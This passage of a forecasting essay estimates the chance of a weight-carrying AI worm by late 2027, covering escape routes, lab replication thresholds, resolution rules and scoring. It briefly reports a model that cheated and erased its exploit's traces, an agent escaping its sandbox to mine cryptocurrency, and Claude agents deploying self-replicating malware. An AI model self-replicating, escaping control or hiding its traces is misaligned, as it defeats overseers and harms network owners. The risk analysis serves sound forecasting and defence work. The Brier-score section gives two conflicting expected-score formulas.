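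It is uncertain whether anyone would identify the worm in time. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the attacking machine, although nobody had suggested this. A worm that did the same would leave download records with a single company, which might notice the pattern. But the podcast host Robert Wiblin describes a model at Anthropic that cheated on a puzzle and designed its exploit to erase itself afterwards. A worm that erased its traces in this way could spread for months before anyone understood what it was. Without the recognition step, the middle set gives 18%, and about 5 of those 18 percentage points are for a worm that nobody identifies in time.

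Dividing the question further can make a forecast worse. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that simple models usually predict as well as complex ones or better, especially when data are scarce, and that every extra input adds a choice by the forecaster that others can't easily check. Extra steps also tend to lower the overall probability. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%, even if several of them were never serious obstacles.

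Publishing the inputs as well as the total also helps. Respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed strongly about how willing states are to attack and how capable mid-level attackers are. A forecaster who puts the probability of release at 0.8 and of survival at 0.25 gets the same 13% as the middle set, but should react quite differently to a report that criminals are testing such a worm.

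### Why the factors move together

If the low and high sets are equally likely to be right, the probability of a worm is the average of 1% and 45%, or 23%. But a forecaster who averages each input before multiplying gets 0.825 × 0.5 × 0.425 × 0.675, or 12%.

The two answers differ because the inputs have common causes. Better open-weight models make it more likely that a worm will fit on available machines, that an amateur can build one, and that its copies will cope with unfamiliar networks. Poorly maintained networks help a worm survive and also make a release more tempting. If one input is high, the others are therefore likely to be high too.

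For two uncertain quantities *X* and *Y*, the average of the product is

average(*XY*) = average(*X*) × average(*Y*) + covariance(*X*, *Y*),

where the covariance is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. Release averages 0.5 across the two sets and is 0.3 above or below that in each. Survival averages 0.425 and is 0.275 above or below. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.275, or about 0.08, so the chance of both is about 0.30 and not 0.21.

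Multiplying is still correct if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A capable worm is much more likely to be released in the high world than in the low one, so given a release, the chance of being in the high world rises from 50% to 84%. The survival estimate should then rise from 0.425 to about 0.61. The correct inputs are roughly 0.83, 0.55, 0.61 and 0.84, which multiply to 23%.

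When people fill in the later boxes, they tend to picture an ordinary year rather than one in which somebody has already released a working AI worm. If the middle set was filled in that way, 13% is too low. Giving the low world a 25% chance, the middle one 50% and the high one 25% produces an overall probability of 18%.

Some links work in the opposite direction. A stealthy worm lasts longer but is harder to recognise, and better models also help defenders find flaws and remove copies. These links reduce the correction but probably don't cancel it, because a worm that spreads widely is also much easier to notice.

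### Adding up the routes

A single product of probabilities does not show that a worm could run on GPU servers or on cheap devices, and that a person could release it or an AI could escape. In designing *RepliBench*, the AI Security Institute used a version of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that distinguishes steps that must all succeed from alternatives where one success is enough. A forecaster can multiply the probabilities of the necessary steps and combine those of the alternatives with the formula given earlier for release and escape.

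The inputs below are again illustrative, chosen so that the total comes out close to the middle set.

| Route | Model fits | Release | Sustains itself | Recognised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU servers, released by a person | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 10% |
| Cheap devices, released by a person | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.7% |
| GPU servers, AI escape | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.4% |
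| Cheap devices, AI escape | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.03% |

If the four routes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 13%. Correlation lowers this combined total, though not the total for a single route. The combined total can't fall below the 10% for the first row, so it isn't very sensitive to how the routes are related. It depends heavily on the first row and would be about 3% without it.

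Escape has a small share because an agent would have to install a model on a captured machine, and there is no confirmed case of this outside the laboratory. An experimental agent came closer, according to a December 2025 study mentioned by Live Science. Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said the agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

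SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model competing objectives for rewriting a shared program. The agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another. This is a reason to take seriously that an agent might start a conventional worm, but a worm that carries a model is a further step. Raising both escape estimates in the table tenfold would increase the total only to about 16%.

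These estimates cover one year. An escape might become much more likely later, as labs give agents longer tasks and more freedom, so its small share here is a poor guide to its share over a decade.

### Checking the result against the base rate

Applying Laplace's rule to the yearly count gave about 17% for the next year. That count covers only confirmed worms, so the 17% should be compared with the 13% estimate, which requires the worm to be recognized, rather than with the 18% estimate.

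The two figures are close given how rough both are. Raising the chance of release from 0.5 to 0.67 or the chance of survival from 0.4 to 0.54 would close the gap on its own, and neither change is outlandish.

The high set gives 45%, more than two and a half times the base rate, so a forecaster who prefers it needs a reason to think 2027 will be very different from the last few years. Rapidly improving small models could be that reason. A forecaster at 1% can fairly object that the rule's starting assumption is too generous, but that alone doesn't bring the figure down to 1%. They also have to believe that release is unlikely and that nearly every released worm would quickly die out.

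A probability of about 15% for a publicly recognised worm by December 2027 is consistent with the middle product, the weighted average of the three worlds, and the base rate. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because several of the inputs rest on the same judgements. A forecaster can also count evidence twice, for example by raising the base rate because small models have improved and then averaging it with a product that already includes those models.

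Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to estimate the overall risk as well as the separate inputs to the model. They compared the overall estimate with the risk calculated from the inputs, since a large gap might mean that the model had left something out.

### Which news should change the forecast

Another laboratory success would mostly affect the first input, which is already 0.9 in the middle set. Raising it to 1 would increase the total only from 13% to 14%. Certainty that somebody will release a capable worm would raise the total to 25%, and certainty that such a worm would sustain itself would raise it to 32%, before accounting for correlation between the factors. The four-route total would also rise only slightly, by less than two percentage points, if small models matched GLM-5.2 on schedule and could run the whole cycle on household devices.

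Bayes' rule gives a more general way to judge news. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and

new odds = old odds × (chance of the news if a worm is coming)/(chance of the news if it isn't).

How much a piece of news should change the forecast depends on how much more likely that news was under one outcome than under the other. The table starts from a probability of 15% and uses illustrative chances for three kinds of news early in the period. The first two rows assume that somebody runs the test and publishes the result.

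| News | Chance if a worm is coming | Chance if not | New forecast if it happens | New forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another worm spreads on an undefended test network | 95% | 85% | 16% | 6% |
| A worm spreads on a defended test network | 60% | 15% | 41% | 8% |
| Investigators find criminal malware running its own model on a victim's machine | 50% | 5% | 64% | 8% |

A success in the next undefended test would be only weak evidence that a worm is coming soon, because people who doubt that would also expect the test to succeed. A failure would be more informative. If a competent team with the newest small models couldn't repeat the Toronto result, the forecast should fall by more than half. News coverage tends to give successes more weight than failures, because a dramatic demonstration is easier to report than a failed attempt to repeat one.

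Finding criminal malware with its own model would be the most useful of the three, even if it had reached only one machine. It would show that someone outside a laboratory had a reason to build such malware, which is the main point forecasters disagree on. A worm confirmed to have spread over several generations would be even stronger evidence, but forecasters could then predict only its growth.

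### When labs drop the threshold

Future evidence will also depend on who keeps testing for replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter level of safeguards. The 2024 version turned it into a "checkpoint" that didn't require those safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI moved replication from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, so replication results no longer delay a release.

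A company with a formal replication threshold has to check each important new model against it. Without one, it may test for replication only when a researcher takes an interest, and with a different method each time. Anthropic is clearly still interested, since it published the work by Zhou and Freeman, but a company that doesn't have to test is more likely to publish a striking result than a dull one. If the labs report nothing about replication in 2027, that will be weaker evidence that their models can't replicate than it would have been under the old policies.

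The loss matters more for forecasts of escape than for forecasts of release by a person, because outsiders can't easily find out what an unreleased model would do inside a lab. The companies' thresholds applied to their own models, whereas a criminal would probably use another developer's open-weight model. Air and colleagues have published their test machines, prompts and scripts, so any competent team can run the same experiment on each new small model. Those results would be a better guide to the first input than the labs' thresholds were, though they wouldn't cover defenders or who might want to release a worm.

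## Checking a prediction after its date

A forecast of about 15% by December 2027 is worth recording only if people who had no part in it can later agree on whether the worm appeared. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, the bettors needed an arbiter to decide who had won, because it was unclear what "regularly" and "restaurant" meant. There would be even more to argue about with an AI worm, since most of the evidence would be on the victims' machines.

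### What Manifold's question requires

The Manifold question on self-replication before 2030 resolves yes if "credible sources" report that an AI system based on a language model or something similar has copied itself onto at least 50 devices. The system must not rely on continued human control. A worm still counts if a victim has to click a link or if it sends data back to its operator, but not if it needs a signal from its operator to keep spreading. At least one copy must also have copied itself, so 50 dormant copies would not be enough.

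At least 10 of the devices must belong to "a different individual or corporation". In the rules' example, one company owns 41 of 50 infected devices. This fails because only nine are outside the company, but one more would be enough. All ten could therefore belong to a single other company.

The rule about dormant copies is also weak. A worm could install itself on 49 devices directly from its starting machine, and one of those copies could then infect a fiftieth. That would be only two generations, which is little evidence that the worm could keep spreading.

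The rules don't mention consent. Air and colleagues had a model copy itself through a chain of machines they had rented from cloud providers. A larger demonstration on 50 rented machines, ten of them from a second provider, would arguably meet every written condition. Only the words "open internet" in the question's title count against it. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" and "spurious resolutions" among the common ways that questions fail, and this would be a good example.

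The table applies the wording to three harder cases. Its last column uses the event defined at the start.

| Case | Manifold's wording | Weight-carrying worm |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt worm reaches 50 email assistants | Probably no | No |
| A worm on 50 machines calls a hosted model | Unclear | No |
| A researcher's test worm escapes and infects 17 outside machines | Possibly yes | Depends on where the model ran and how many generations there were |

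A prompt worm copies text without moving any AI system to a new device. Even counting devices would be difficult, because the assistants of 50 companies may all run on the same provider's servers.

If a worm calls a hosted model, how the question resolves depends on whether "AI system" includes the model or only the program that calls it. A trader on another Manifold market pointed out that such a virus replicates but its language model does not. The creator of the older Manifold market on AI malware ruled such cases out because he thought nobody could distinguish a botnet owned by an AI from one run by a person with AI's help. Two questions on the same site could therefore resolve differently after the same attack.

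Suppose the Toronto worm had infected all 33 machines in its test network, then escaped and infected 17 more. The total would be 50, with more than 10 under different ownership. Manifold's rules explicitly allow accidents, but about two-thirds of the machines would belong to people who had infected them on purpose.

### Rules that strangers could apply

A stricter set of rules for the December 2027 forecast might look like this.

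| Point to settle | Rule |
|---|---|
| Where the model ran | On compromised machines. Infected machines without a GPU may use a captured GPU host, but not a hosted model or the attacker's own server |
| Machines | At least 50, excluding any that belong to the people who built or tested the worm |
| Owners | At least 10 unrelated owners, none of whom agreed to take part |
| Generations | At least three in one chain |
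| Human direction | People may write instructions before release. Afterwards nobody chooses targets, repairs failed copies or sends commands that the worm needs |
| Evidence | A sample from a victim's machine, logs that connect the copies in the chain, and two independent analyses |
| Judge | Three named people with no stake in the answer |
| Dates | The worm meets the conditions by 5 December 2027. The judges give a provisional answer six months later and a final one three years later |

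The numbers are partly arbitrary. The fifty-machine minimum makes the question easier to compare with Manifold's, but it would exclude a worm that reached 40 machines over five generations. The 15% estimate had no such minimum, so the probability under these rules should be somewhat lower.

The rule about the model has to cover worms in which only some copies use a model on compromised machines. In the GPU tests by Guan and colleagues, a worm that repeatedly failed to install its own model could still launch a copy that used the researchers' shared pool. A real worm might do the same with a stolen account at a model provider. Judges should then count only the copies that used a model on compromised machines.

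The judges should also record whether a person released the worm or an AI escaped, so that forecasters can score the two routes separately.

### A real sample is not enough

Antivirus researchers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they knew of many viruses that had never spread outside a collection. WildList Organization's *The WildList* (1995) listed only viruses that a participating expert had received and positively identified. According to Virus Bulletin's *WildLists*, a virus counted as "In the Wild" once at least two of the list's reporters had submitted it. The security company Cyren says the sample also had to replicate and come from a real customer.

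Two reports are less convincing if they come from the same source. In *The WildList—Still Useful?*, one of the list's reporters explained that some of his company's partners and distributors around the world were also reporters. They were likely to send their samples to his company for analysis, so several reports could rest on one laboratory's work. The same could happen with an AI worm if two security companies based their reports on the same file.

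The WildList no longer exists. The testing organisation AMTSO runs a successor called ThreatList, but only approved participants can use it. A forecasting question about an AI worm therefore has to include its own rules for what counts as evidence.

The PromptLock case shows why the sample should come from a victim. In 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* reports that ESET learned two days later that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files for malware, without clearly marking it as academic work. PromptLock didn't work outside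 the laboratory.

ESET's PromptLock sample was real and did use a language model. ESET was wrong about who had made it and whether anybody had attacked a victim with it, which a sample alone can't establish. The WildList's requirement of a real customer would have excluded PromptLock. Infosecurity Magazine later corrected its story, but a judge who had settled a question on the day of the announcement would have got it wrong.

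### How long to wait

Judges can also get a question wrong because nobody has found the worm yet. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, came to light in July 2010, and the security company Symantec says the oldest version then known dated from 2009. Symantec later identified an older version, Stuxnet 0.5, and found that it was in the wild by November 2007, at least 32 months before anyone discovered Stuxnet.

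eWeek reported that somebody submitted an older version of Stuxnet to a public scanning service in 2007, years before Symantec connected the file to the worm.

Suppose a forecaster in 2006 had asked whether a worm designed to sabotage industrial equipment would spread by the end of 2008. At the deadline, the answer would have been no. It would still have been no after Stuxnet was discovered in 2010, because the oldest version then known was from 2009. The answer changed to yes more than two years later, when Symantec described an earlier version, Stuxnet 0.5.

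A worm could remain undiscovered through any waiting period. In April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne publicly described fast16, self-spreading sabotage malware from some 21 years earlier, in 2005 (The Hacker News, 2026). According to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*, fast16 did not spread to machines with certain security products, which would have helped it stay hidden.

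Stuxnet and fast16 were probably built by states for secret use, so they are extreme cases of late discovery. A worm that carries model weights should be easier to find. A three-year delay is a compromise that would catch many late discoveries without making forecasters wait decades for their scores. They can learn from the provisional answer in the meantime, as long as everybody accepts that it can change.

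### Who decides

One Manifold market on AI replication resolves on evidence that its creator finds "compelling". Metaculus settles every question in its competitions at its sole discretion. Both rules guarantee an answer but don't help forecasters predict it. A panel that publishes its reasons would be slower, but its decisions would be easier to check.

But detailed rules can drift away from what people thought they were predicting. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, describes people who lose otherwise correct bets on technicalities. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes one such market, in which many traders lost real money. Metaculus advises question writers to make a question's title match its resolution conditions. Stating the question's purpose also helps, because judges can use it to decide cases that the rules missed. The purpose of this question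 is to find out whether an AI worm can keep spreading without anybody's hosted compute.

### Rewriting "months away, if that"

Lemmer-Webber's prediction lacks a deadline, but her description of the worm is specific enough to build a question on:

> Between 5 March 2026 and 5 March 2027, will malware directed by a language model spread from one open-source project to at least ten others with unrelated maintainers, using credentials found on infected machines? To count, it must spread through at least three generations with no human direction after release. The model may run anywhere.

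"Months" can naturally mean about a year at most, and "if that" suggests something shorter. A second version with a deadline of 5 September 2026 would test the shorter reading. That version has already resolved no, unless someone discovers a worm from before that date.

The rewritten question leaves out two things Lemmer-Webber expected, that the worm would start through an AI coding or review tool and that it would switch techniques between attacks. If a worm met every other condition but began with a stolen password, most people would say she had been right about the important part. Those two details work better as separate questions. The rewritten question still requires a model to direct the malware, so the Shai-Hulud wave of May 2026, which ran a fixed script, doesn't count.

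Nobody else can supply the missing probability. "I'm convinced" could mean 70% or 99%, and those two forecasts would get very different scores.

### Rewriting the end-of-2026 projection

Zhou and Freeman did give a date, but only on the condition that small models keep improving at their past rate. If progress slows and no small model reaches GLM-5.2's level, the statement is still not false, because its condition was not met. A scorable version has to drop the condition:

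> Will an open-weight model with at most 30 billion parameters, released by 31 December 2026, reach all eight machines in at least 14 of 20 trials of the spreading test that GLM-5.2 passed, using the same tools and instructions?

The original test had five trials, which is too few for a reliable pass mark. With a pass mark of four, a model whose true success rate is 80% would fail about a quarter of the time, and one whose true rate is 50% would pass about 19% of the time. With 20 trials and a pass mark of 14, these error rates fall to about 9% and 6%.

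The model must exist by the deadline, but the test can come later, say by the end of June 2027. If nobody runs the test, the question should be voided, because resolving it as no would reward sceptics for a test that never happened. A separate question could ask whether a small model has matched GLM-5.2's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, since a model could match that score without passing the test, or the reverse.

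Anyone checking the prediction should work from the original post. The summary under the headline of *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes the claim that self-spreading AI "could arrive this year". If no worm appeared by the end of the year, that summary would look wrong, but this wouldn't count against the projection, which was only about capability.

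### What nine quiet months mean

Lemmer-Webber's post was exactly nine months old on 5 December 2026. No public report describes a worm that fits her prediction, or one that carries model weights.

How much this counts against "months away" depends on what the alternative is. Suppose that one forecaster thinks the median wait is six months, so that the worm is as likely to appear before then as after, and another thinks it is 30 months. If the hazard (the chance that the worm appears in the next short period, given that it hasn't yet) is constant, the chance of no worm after *t* months with a median wait of *m* is

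0.5^(*t*/*m*).

This gives a nine-month quiet period a probability of 35% on the faster view and 81% on the slower one, so it is about 2.3 times as likely on the slower view. Someone who started undecided should now give the slower view about 70%. Someone who initially thought the faster view three times as likely should still favor it slightly, at about 57%.

The ratio changes if the assumptions do.

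| Assumption | Chance of nine quiet months, median of 6 months | Chance of nine quiet months, median of 30 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, every worm identified | 35% | 81% | 2.3 |
| Hazard rises steadily from zero, every worm identified | 21% | 94% | 4.5 |
| Constant hazard, a 50% chance that a worm would have been identified by now | 68% | 91% | 1.3 |

The chance of a first worm in any given month plausibly rises over time, because small models keep improving. If so, months without a reported worm are stronger evidence against the faster forecast, which would have put most of the risk in the later months. Poor detection weakens this evidence and could remove most of it, because a worm might have spread unnoticed.

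Nine months is also too short to distinguish between forecasts of a late arrival. A 15% chance each year implies a median wait of about 51 months and an 89% chance of nine months without a worm. That chance is only 1.1 times the one implied by a median wait of 30 months.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the usual way to score a probability. For a forecast *p* it is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If no worm appears, a 10% forecast scores 0.01 and a 60% forecast scores 0.36. If one does appear, they score 0.81 and 0.16.

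Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

If the true chance of the event is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)², where lower is better. The first term is the same for every forecaster, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*. With a true chance of 15%, a 10% forecast has an expected score of 0.13 and a 60% forecast has 0.33.

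Brier scores barely differ between very small probabilities. If a worm appears, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% score 0.980 and 0.998, although the second forecaster gave odds about ten times longer. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates the two forecasts more clearly, at 4.6 and 6.9. It suits questions on which some people are almost certain that nothing will happen.

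Neither rule can reliably rank forecasters on one event. If no worm appears that year, anyone who said 0% gets the best score, even if they were guessing. Suppose the true chance was 40%, and one forecaster said 40% and another said 15%. The second forecaster is less accurate but still gets the better score 60% of the time. If each repeats their forecast on ten independent questions with the same true chance, the less accurate forecaster comes out ahead only 17% of the time, and with 50 questions about 3%.

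The first AI worm can appear only once, but forecasters can answer many questions about the milestones leading up to it. The forecasts and outcomes below are made up.

| Question for the end of 2027 | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Outcome | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model passes the spreading test | 95% | 60% | Yes | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| A worm spreads on a defended test network | 70% | 30% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.49 |
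| Investigators find criminal malware running its own model on a victim's machine | 70% | 15% | No | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| A weight-carrying worm spreads in the wild | 60% | 10% | No | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | | 0.24 | 0.17 |

On the last question alone, B looks far better than A, but B's lead over all four questions is much smaller. The table also shows that A was right about what models could do but overestimated how keen criminals were to use them, while B misjudged the models but was closer on the criminals. If A's reasoning about models was better, A's forecast about the next capability deserves attention even though the worm did not appear.

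The milestones are correlated because one very good open-weight model could settle several at once, so four such questions provide less information than four unrelated ones. A series should include some questions that will probably resolve yes, because if they all resolve no, the most sceptical forecaster will score best.

### Warnings that change the outcome

Some predictions are also warnings that people may act on. Lemmer-Webber told open-source developers not to rely on AI coding and review tools. Stanciuc reports that researchers at Anthropic suggested internet providers could watch for large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate, and quarantine infected customers. If enough people took such advice, a worm might never appear, even though the warning had been correct when written.

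Better defences would also weaken the evidence from the nine months without a worm. If defences had halved the hazard after the first three months, the chance of no worm over the nine months would be 50% with an original median of six months and 87% with one of 30 months. The ratio between those chances would fall from 2.3 to 1.7.

When a predicted worm doesn't appear, the forecaster can claim that the warning prevented it. That claim needs evidence that people took precautions, such as fewer TV boxes with open debugging ports or open-source projects dropping automated review. There is no sign that many developers gave up AI tools after March, so Lemmer-Webber's advice is a poor explanation for the months without a worm.

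Forecasters can largely account for defensive measures in advance by publishing separate probabilities with and without them. Someone might give a worm on household devices a 20% chance if internet providers do nothing and 8% if most of them start quarantining infected customers. If they think the two cases are equally likely, their overall forecast is 14%. The overall forecast is scored whatever the providers do, because it covers both cases. Of the two conditional forecasts, only the one that matches what the providers did is scored.

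A warning can also make the event more likely by giving someone the idea or a design to copy. Cabir spread only after its author posted the code. A published deadline may also challenge someone hoping to release the first worm. A prediction market with large real-money stakes could create a worse incentive, since a trader could bet on a worm and then release one.
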